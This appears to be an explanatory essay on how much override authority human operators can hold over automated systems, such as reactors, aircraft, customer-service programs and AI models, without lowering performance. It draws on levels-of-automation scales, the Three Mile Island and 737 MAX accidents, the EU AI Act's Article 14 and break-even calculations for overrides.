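# Balanced human control: how far operators can override automated systems without lowering performance

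## What it means to override an automated system

Balanced human control is the most authority a person can have over an automated system while the two together still perform acceptably. The term has no settled technical definition. The idea applies wherever a machine acts on its own and a person nearby can step in, from a nuclear reactor's emergency pumps to a phone camera's autofocus.

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. The operator is the person who supervises or uses such a system and may intervene in it. An override is any action by the operator that replaces, changes or cancels what the system would otherwise do. Examples include tapping the screen to move a camera's focus, or a doctor rejecting a dose recommended by software,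 if the recommendation would otherwise have stood. The operator's authority is what both the rules and the equipment allow the operator to override. It does not depend on how often the operator uses it. A pilot who never touches the autopilot's disconnect button has as much authority over the autopilot as one who presses it on every flight.

According to the FAA's chapter, the user should stay in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. The chapter therefore recommends providing a manual override and not letting the automation veto the user's actions, except when the user has too little time to decide. It also recommends automating a function only if doing so improves the system's performance. Designers are expected to balance the efficiency of automation against the operator's ability to take over in an emergency, but the chapter doesn't quantify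 that balance.

### Approving, supervising and steering together

Operators can have authority over an automated system in quite different ways. Suppose a program drafts replies to a company's customers. If a clerk must press "send" on every draft, engineers usually call the clerk a human *in* the loop. If the program sends the replies itself and the clerk can stop or rewrite any of them, they usually call the clerk a human *on* the loop. In that case, replies go out even when the clerk isn't paying attention.

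Baum and Laux, who set out this distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), treat it as a difference in kind. The first clerk is a necessary part of the process that produces the output, while the second stands outside that process and can correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who oversee AI systems, adopts the distinction and classes human oversight, in the sense that matters for responsibility, as corrective. On this view, routine approval is a step in production. That seems right about the structure but a little too simple about practice, since a clerk who reads every draft and refuses the bad ones is plainly correcting the program. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises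 grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system.

Supervisory control is an older name for supervising with a right to intervene. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, list the supervisor's five tasks in order: planning the job, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the computer as it works, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. An override is a form of intervening, and it depends heavily on monitoring, because an operator who has not noticed a fault has no reason to step in.

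In shared control, the operator and the system shape the same action at the same time. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) contrasts it with full remote operation and full autonomy, and gives the example of an operator and a robotic arm inserting a needle into soft tissue together. Some researchers call the same arrangement shared autonomy. Its central part is the arbitration mechanism, the rule that sets how much the person's input and the machine's input each count at a given moment. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of such systems, reports that too little autonomy overloads the user and too much erodes the user's sense of control. An override in shared control has no clear starting point, because a person who pushes harder on the joystick is already overriding the system to some degree. The arbitration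 rule determines how much of that push reaches the arm.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for describing how much a machine does by itself comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and of the arms and sensors mounted on them. The scale has ten levels, condensed below.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains to the operator |
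|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job the operator has fully worked out | Every decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | A free choice |
| 3 | Helps with the options and suggests one | Following or ignoring the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Giving or withholding approval |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it well in advance | Stopping it in time |
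| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asking for a report |
| 9 | Does the whole job and selects what to report | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job and whether to report | Nothing certain |

A distracted operator who doesn't respond holds up the action at level 5, because the computer waits for approval, but lets it go ahead at level 6. Above level 6 the scale includes no power to stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale therefore uses one number for both how much the operator can change and how much the operator knows, though a designer may want to set those separately.

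In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the description by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can then decide how far to automate each stage. For instance, hospital software might collect and analyse scans almost unaided while a doctor makes every decision about treatment. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation replaces some of people's work and changes the work left to them.

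The levels have had plenty of critics. Tsamados and colleagues observe that designers have no proper guidance on how to apply them in different settings, and that even the scale's original authors lost some of their enthusiasm for it. The habit of counting levels has outlived the criticism. Car makers and regulators use a scale of six for self-driving vehicles, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Their levels follow the role of the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (Their "operator" is only the user at the lowest level, who directs all the work.)

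Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imagined agent that helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, tools and assignment at every level. As a collaborator, the user can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time. As a consultant, the user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control. The designer therefore chooses how much authority the operator has, and a more capable system does not by itself settle that choice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, has since adopted these five levels.

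### Control and automation as separate quantities

Scales of this kind run along a single line, with the person in charge at one end and the machine at the other, so more automation always means less control for the operator. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this trade-off and drew human control and computer automation as separate axes, so that a design can score high on both.

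One of his examples is a household thermostat. The resident sees the room's temperature and the current setting, changes the setting, and hears the heating start. The thermostat then holds the new temperature without further attention. Another is the phone camera, which adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand while the user frames the picture, chooses a mode and edits the result. If the camera focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can correct it by touching the screen. With both devices, the person chooses the goal and the machine carries it out, and the person can immediately see what the machine is doing and correct it in a second.

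Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation, but not for everything. Airbags need high automation and low human control because they have to fire faster than anyone could approve. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano call for high human control and low automation because people want to do them themselves. He also identifies two danger zones, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later review, calls over-automation and over-control. His remedy for excessive human control is often an interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. Jet pilots, for example, can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

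The thermostat and the camera show that more automation need not mean less control, but they are easy cases. A wrong setting causes only a chilly room or a blurred photograph, and the user can correct it. Where a mistaken override can destroy something, added control may lower performance even in a well-designed system, as the use of interlocks implies. Shneiderman's chart has no scale on either axis, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do, so a designer cannot use the chart to determine how much control is too much.

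### Two accidents

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then jammed open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, while cooling water escaped through it as steam.

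About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the cooling system. The operators soon cut them back. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured whether water covered the core, so the operators judged by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was high, and they feared the tank would fill completely, which their training had taught them to prevent. The core overheated and partly melted. The radioactive releases were small, and the commission reports no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

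If the operators had left the pumps running, the accident would very probably have stayed minor. Cutting back the flow was a harmful override, one that makes the outcome worse than the system's own action would have. But it was hardly reckless, because the operators had good reason to believe the reactor held enough water, and the NRC blames equipment failures and design faults as well as the staff's mistakes.

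The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it worked. MCAS operated in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When either of two sensors registered that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software moved the stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

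On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. Shortly before impact, the crew appear to have restored power to the motor. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

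These pilots had authority as defined earlier, and a different Lion Air crew had used the same authority successfully. The day before the first crash, on the same aircraft with the same fault, the captain flipped the cutout switches and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crews who died had to find that remedy while several alarms were sounding. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the fault and respond promptly, but its simulator tests did not include the false sensor reading or the warnings that came with it. Shneiderman adds that the manual did not mention MCAS.

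The difficulty of regaining control does not fully explain the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, writes that Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors. Investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The planned repair nonetheless directly addressed the conflict between pilot and software. An FAA official told Congress that the revised MCAS could not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could act only once unless the problem had fully cleared (Shepardson, 2019).

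The central question is how much authority an operator can have over an automated system before overall performance falls below an agreed minimum. The answer depends on the setting. A designer who had studied only the Three Mile Island accident might lock operators out of the emergency pumps, and one who had studied only the 737 MAX crashes might give pilots final authority over everything, but each rule would fail in the other setting. Long reliance on automation can also erode the skills operators need to take over.

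Several fields study how far operators can override automated systems without lowering performance, mostly under other names. Roboticists call it shared control or shared autonomy. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use the terms supervisory control, levels of automation and function allocation. Researchers who study courts, hospitals and firms ask how much discretion people should have over algorithmic recommendations, and writers on AI policy usually say "human oversight" or "meaningful human control".

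## Defining the performance to protect and the control to keep

Once somebody has decided what counts as performance and what counts as authority, the problem of setting the operator's authority fits on one line. Choose

the greatest *C* such that *P*(*C*) ≥ *P*₀ − *δ*.

*C* is the operator's authority. *P*(*C*) is the combined performance of the operator and the system with that authority, including the effect of any overrides the operator actually makes. *P*₀ is a reference level and *δ* (delta) is the largest acceptable loss, so the right-hand side is the performance floor. Whoever sets *δ* should do so before seeing any results, because someone who knows them can choose a margin that lets a favourite arrangement pass.

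Take the program that answers a company's customers while a clerk can step in. Suppose the company tries four arrangements and counts the share of queries resolved correctly. (The figures are invented.)

| What the clerk may override | Queries resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| Refunds | 94% |
| Refunds and complaints | 91% |
| Every reply | 88% |

With a margin of two percentage points, how much the clerk may override depends on the reference. If *P*₀ is the system working alone, the floor is 88% and the clerk may override every reply. If *P*₀ is the best arrangement tested, the floor is 92% and the clerk may override only refunds. If the company has promised its customers 90%, the floor is 90%, with no margin subtracted, and the clerk may override refunds and complaints.

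Comparing with the system alone is lenient because, in the example, it lets the clerk's bad overrides cancel everything the good ones gained. Comparing with the best arrangement tested is strict, and the result depends on which arrangements were tested. A better fifth arrangement would raise the floor and might take authority away from the clerk. A required minimum makes sense where a regulator or a contract already sets one, but it allows performance to fall to that minimum even when something better was available. Where safety is at stake, it is probably wise to check against both the required minimum and the best arrangement tested, and to explain any large gap between them.

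### What to count as performance

The closest formal precedent for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Such a program normally recommends one action in each situation. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wanted to leave doctors some choice, so their program offers a set of actions instead. It makes the sets as large as possible in total, on condition that in every situation *s*

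*W*(*s*) ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *B*(*s*).

*B*(*s*) is the best expected result from situation *s* onwards. *W*(*s*) is the expected result if the user always picks the worst action on offer. The margin, *ε* (epsilon), is written as a proportion, so when *ε* is 0.05, even this user can expect at least 95% of *B*(*s*).

Under a worst-case measure like this one, giving operators more authority can only lower measured performance or leave it unchanged, because the old worst choice is still available after the program adds an option. Average performance can rise, because an operator who knows something the system doesn't may use the extra option well. In a web navigation experiment, Milani Fard and Pineau found that people who received hints based on these sets did better than people working alone or the computer alone. It seems to have helped both to narrow people's options and to leave them some choice.

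Designers can protect worst-case performance, which guards against a bad operator, or average performance, which relies on a typical one. Protecting the average seems reasonable when mistakes are small and frequent, as with customer replies, but much less reasonable for a reactor's emergency pumps.

Checking each permitted choice separately is also not enough. Imagine a delivery route with ten junctions, where at each one the driver may take a detour that adds 5% to the best possible journey time. Each detour alone is within a 5% margin, but a driver who takes all ten needs 50% longer. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that makes this mistake, accepting any action that would be good enough if all later choices were perfect. In a simulated path-finding task, the method lost more performance than the margin allowed when the margin was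 below 4%, and offered barely more choice in return. Choices at different points therefore have to share one margin, and a designer has to decide where the operator's freedom is worth most.

Tang and colleagues applied their method to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Every four hours, the program chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. The researchers estimated how patients would fare under these choices compared with the program's single best recommendations. One statistical method gave a loss of about 8% and another about 3%, so whether the choices stayed within the 5% margin on average depended on the method. This is one reason testing the margin needs its own statistics.

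Tang and colleagues measured performance by survival. Their program often rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. They suspect that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference to whether they lived, but a patient's family would still see the two treatments as different. The researchers sensibly left the doctor to weigh side effects and preferences when choosing within the set, so the calculation itself protects only survival. A measure that omits something important can also lead the system itself to make bad choices, which is a separate problem from the size of the margin.

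Tang and colleagues prefer a proportional margin to a fixed one, because a loss that a healthy patient can bear may be devastating to a sick one. Suppose one patient has a 98% chance of survival and another has 10%. A fixed margin of five percentage points would let the sicker patient's chance fall by half, to 5%, while a proportional margin of 5% would let it fall only to 9.5%. But the proportional margin would also let the healthier patient's chance fall to 93.1%, more than tripling the risk of death, from 2% to 6.9%. For rare disasters, a margin on the harm itself would probably protect people better than a margin on the success rate.

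Speed and safety can require opposite changes to the operator's authority. If the company with the clerk measured performance by how fast customers got a reply, nearly every intervention would count as a loss, including one that stopped a mistaken refund. One remedy is to combine the outcomes into a single score, but then a large gain in speed can offset a small loss of safety without anyone agreeing to that trade-off. Another is to set a minimum for each outcome and give the operator the most authority that still keeps every outcome at or above its minimum. This is more transparent, but each added minimum can only reduce the operator's authority, and enough of them may leave the operator with none.

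### What to count as control

Authority is harder to quantify than performance. Milani Fard and Pineau add up the number of permitted actions over all situations, while Tang and colleagues take the average number per situation. Counting is simple, but it gives a choice among five similar doses a higher score than a choice between operating and not operating. A designer can also raise the score by adding options where they matter least. In the sepsis study, the healthier patients had more acceptable treatments on average than the sicker ones. Milani Fard and Pineau mention a variant that sums the logarithms of the counts, so that going from one option to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This favours spreading options across situations.

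An organisation can also measure the share of decisions that the operator may override. This figure is easy to audit, but an organisation can easily use it to overstate the operator's control. A clerk who can override 95% of replies has little real control if the other 5% include every large refund. Weighting decisions by what is at stake would help, although somebody would have to justify the weights.

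Neither count shows whether the system carries out orders. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnosis made by software. The software must let the doctor change the diagnosis, and the change must take effect. The chance that an order takes effect is therefore a further measure of control, and it must be measured over a stated period. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the switches on the control wheel could stop MCAS for only a few seconds at a time, so the pilots' orders worked nearly every time when measured over one second but not when measured over several minutes.

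Multiplying the share of decisions an operator may override by the share of override orders that take effect gives the share of decisions the operator can actually change. If an operator may override 80% of decisions and 90% of the orders take effect, the operator can change 72% of decisions. It is better to report all three figures, because a low result caused by narrow permissions needs a different fix from one caused by unreliable equipment.

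### Feeling in control

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) suggests that simply asking operators whether they feel in control could give misleading answers. In its experiment, the 34 people whose data were analysed watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. Participants chose the direction themselves in some trials and had to press the key selected by the computer in others. The computer was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate, and it displayed its confidence in its choice in half of the trials.

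A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two. People tend to perceive a shorter delay between a deliberate action and its effect, so psychologists use this shortening, called temporal binding, as an indirect sign of felt control. Participants underestimated the delay by about 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable one. By this measure, they felt most in control with the least reliable system, even though they chose correctly more often with the most reliable one (83% against 78%) and were far more satisfied with it. Reliability affected binding only when the computer displayed its confidence. When it did not, binding was stronger in trials where the computer chose the direction and participants had no actual control over it.

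Vantrepotte and colleagues propose that a poor assistant makes people put more effort into the task, and that temporal binding reflects this effort. If so, the experiment may be weaker evidence about the feeling of control than it appears. However, other studies also suggest that how much control people feel can differ from how much they have. Vantrepotte and colleagues describe a pointing task by Wen and colleagues in which participants felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. They also cite Ueda and colleagues, who found that felt control rose with low to medium automation but fell once automation passed 90%, while performance kept improving. Designers should therefore measure *C* from the rules, the equipment and the record of what happened to each order. It is worth asking operators separately how much control they feel,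 because this may affect whether they accept the system.

### Authority kept for reasons other than performance

So far, authority has had to stay within the limits that performance allows. Many people think a person should keep some authority even if that lowers performance. This idea is usually called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaigning organisation Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

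The most developed account of meaningful human control comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) summarises its two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both how it works and what is morally at stake, so that others can trace its behaviour back to that person's understanding.

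Neither condition requires anybody to operate the controls. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes several ways to keep control over an autonomous weapon. People can watch it constantly and step in when necessary, but they can also confine it in advance to an operational "box". A commander who only sets the box may have meaningful control but no power to override the weapon once it is on its way, so meaningful human control is not simply a large value of *C*.

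The main reason to keep human control is responsibility. If a system harms someone and nobody could have foreseen or prevented it, there may be no one to hold properly responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They imagine a car that can complete a whole trip by itself but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over, without checking whether the driver is alert. Naming the driver as responsible formally fills the gap, but whether this is fair depends on what the driver could have done in the time available.

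A second reason is legitimacy, the right to make a decision. Liu and Xu argue that society, not programmers alone, should decide whether a self-driving car puts its passengers or pedestrians first. This argument doesn't depend on society's answer being more accurate, and it is unclear what accuracy would mean here. It supports public control over the system's aims more directly than a right to override each action.

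Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) report in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that most of the five experts in their focus group thought a good outcome does not prove meaningful human control and a bad one does not disprove it, since a person in full control can still make a mistake. Outcomes over many situations are better evidence than any single one. The group discussed a robot that searches burning buildings and passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator, such as whether to protect the firefighters if victims would then go without rescue. The robot makes the other decisions itself, but the operator can step in if it wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine. All five experts saw an overloaded operator's failure to step in as a sign that control was missing.

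Two of the experts also thought that failures to step in matter much more than needless interventions. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions for itself. One operator takes over nine of them, along with 27 routine decisions. Another takes over only four decisions, all of them sensitive. The first operator was right to step in only a quarter of the time and the second every time, but by the experts' standard the first has more meaningful control. A designer concerned with override precision, the share of outcome-changing overrides that improve the result, would probably prefer the second. Five people in a single conversation can't settle how much worse it is to miss a sensitive decision, and 27 needless interruptions surely have drawbacks in a burning building. But the example does show why a score for good overrides cannot also serve as a score for control.

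Authority of this kind adds a second condition, *C* ≥ *C*min, where *C*min is the least authority the operator must have regardless of the effect on performance. This condition can conflict with the performance floor. If the law gave the clerk in the earlier example the right to reverse every reply, performance would be 88%, below the 92% floor derived from the best arrangement tested. No value of *C* would then meet both conditions, and the company would have to improve the program or the clerk's training, openly accept a larger loss, or stop using the program for that work.

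### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets such a requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop that creates a new danger, such as cutting the power to a moving car, would presumably not meet this requirement.

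The operator must have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't set a minimum level of performance or quantify how much authority is enough. It is most specific about remote biometric identification, for example by face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

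The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them shortly beforehand, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

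### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He has since pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

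Green's more serious charge is that the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. If judges cannot tell a bad score from a good one, that freedom gives defendants little protection, yet it helped to justify using the score. Oversight also gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition match, officials blamed the detectives. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence for public review and approval before adopting the algorithm.

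One reply is that oversight need not stand alone. Article 14 describes it as a protection against risks that persist after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems have been applied, so a provider cannot lawfully offer a human reviewer in place of a sound system. Another is that oversight can improve to some extent, as Green concedes, and that Article 14 requires more than a person's nominal presence. A third is that without any right to override, an official who saw an obvious error would have to let it stand. Green's evidence that people miss many errors does not justify ignoring the ones they catch.

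These replies are stronger against abolishing oversight, which Green does not propose, than against his demand for evidence. Responsibility or legitimacy may justify a right to override even if that right improves nothing. But an agency that defends an algorithm by saying that people will catch its mistakes is making a claim about *P*(*C*), one it can test before anyone relies on it. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test. It does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and much will depend on whether regulators read that word as requiring providers to show that their overseers catch errors.

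## Calculating when an override improves the result

Operators who can correct a system's wrong outputs can also change right outputs to wrong ones, so counting the errors they catch is not enough to tell whether their overrides help. That depends on how often they make each kind of change and how much harm each mistake does.

### The break-even rule

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a refund. The system errs in a share *e* of cases. The operator corrects a share *h* of those errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. An error the operator misses costs *c*ₘ, and a correct output the operator spoils costs *c*ₛ. Averaged over all cases, overrides save *e* × *h* × *c*ₘ and lose (1 − *e*) × *f* × *c*ₛ, so they help when

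*e* × *h* × *c*ₘ > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *c*ₛ.

Every override of a two-way decision either corrects an error or spoils a correct output. Override precision is therefore *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*), and the rule becomes

override precision > *c*ₛ / (*c*ₘ + *c*ₛ).

If missing an error is as bad as spoiling a correct output, more than half of the overrides must be right to improve the result. If missing an error is nine times as bad, more than one in ten must be right. If spoiling a correct output is nine times as bad, more than nine in ten must be right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this for equally bad mistakes. When an AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer they share, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more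 than half the time.

The second form is convenient because an organisation can estimate precision by checking only the cases that operators overrode. To estimate *h*, it must also look for errors in the cases they left alone. But precision does not measure how much the overrides improve the result. For example, the firefighting robot's more precise operator missed six of the ten sensitive decisions. The rule also leaves out the operator's time. If every case takes time to check, the net benefit of the overrides must outweigh that time too.

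With more than two options, an operator can replace one wrong answer with another. Such an override makes no difference if all wrong answers are equally bad, so *h* should count only the errors that the operator changes to the right answer. If some wrong answers are worse than others, the calculation must include the gain or loss from each kind of change. Errors are also harder to correct, because knowing that the system is wrong no longer reveals the right answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed paid raters up to three candidate answers from an AI model, in random order. On a test of spotting deceptive AI behaviour, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

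### The same operator with a better system

Suppose a system makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the operator corrects half of them, and a system error and a mistaken override are equally harmful. The operator gains 30 correct results, so they can wrongly override at most 30 of the 940 correct outputs, or 3.2%, without lowering performance. If an upgrade cuts the errors to 20 and the operator still corrects half, the limit falls to 10 of 980 correct outputs, or about 1.0%.

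An operator who spoils 2% of correct outputs would therefore add about 11 correct results per thousand with the old system but, behaving the same way, lose about 10 with the new one. To break even, the operator had to be about 16 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one before the upgrade, and must be 49 times as likely after it. In practice, the operator's overrides may reduce performance even more after the upgrade, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and people tend to check less carefully as a system improves.

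The operator can reasonably keep the authority to override even after the balance turns negative. The break-even point is where *P*(*C*), the performance of operator and system together, equals that of the system alone. If the performance floor is one percentage point below the system alone, an operator who loses about 10 results in a thousand is just within it. The relative harm of each kind of error can matter even more. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the operator of the upgraded system prevents harm equivalent to 100 spoiled outputs while spoiling about 20, which is clearly worthwhile.

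### Choosing between a person and a machine

Human factors researchers have long used this kind of calculation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses it to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The method requires the probability of a failure, the probability that the person and the machine will each miss one or raise a false alarm, and the benefit or harm that results from right and wrong decisions. The designer then picks whichever has the better expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

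Whether a person or a machine makes the better decision can depend on how often failures occur. For example, a machine might miss 2% of failures and raise a false alarm in 5% of normal checks, while a person misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 1%. Suppose a missed failure does as much harm as 100 false alarms. If there is one failure in every 1,000 checks, the machine's mistakes over those checks do as much harm as about 52 false alarms and the person's as much as about 30, so the person is the better choice. If there are ten failures in every 1,000 checks, the totals are about 70 and 210, so the machine is much better.

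An expected value is an average, so it has the drawback already described for reactors. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. They compare people and machines to decide which should do a job, whereas the break-even rule is for deciding whether a person should be able to override a machine that already does it. A person who would do the job worse than the machine may still be useful as a check on it.

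### Private information

When an override improves the result, the usual reason is that the operator has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. Suppose a program that answers customers gets 60 replies in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk writing every reply unaided would get 150 wrong. A delivery firm went on strike this morning, but the program has no information about the strike, and 20 of its 60 errors are promises of parcels that will not arrive. If the clerk corrects only those 20, the errors fall from 60 to 40, even though the clerk is much less accurate than the program overall. If the clerk replaces every reply he or she would have written differently, the errors rise to 150.

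Psychologists use the term "broken leg" cases, after an example by Paul Meehl, for cases in which a person knows a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this idea mathematically. In its model, a person and an AI together outperform either alone over a wider range of AI ability when their information overlaps less. Once the AI is strong enough, it is better to bypass the person.

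People can also be right where a system is wrong simply because they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI's plan was dangerous or its statements deceptive. Panels of raters, usually three, were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always following the panel instead of Sonnet would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but always choosing whichever was right would raise it to 78.0%.

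Nobody knows in advance whether the person or the model is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between people and models, mostly based on how confident each was. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a wider gap in ability. The AI model was right on 68.9% of the questions and the majority answer from human raters on 49.9%, but people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. Combining the answers raised accuracy to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

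Private information helps an operator more than making different mistakes from the system does, because the operator then often knows which case to override as well as the right answer. The clerk who knows about the strike also knows which replies it affects. The raters in these experiments had no such signal, so their results probably understate what an operator with local knowledge can add. The results also give operators reason to doubt an override based only on a feeling that a case is special. Researchers would have to measure whether real operators save their overrides for cases where they have private information, as economists have attempted with judges who set bail.

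### When a poor aid makes people worse

A system can also be so unreliable that its operator would do better without it. The best-known estimate of this threshold comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who combined the results of earlier experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than with none when its reliability was below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it. When an aid is above the threshold and more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person relied on the aid completely.

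A later experiment is consistent with this estimate but doesn't narrow it much. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable in a task with two possible answers. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not.

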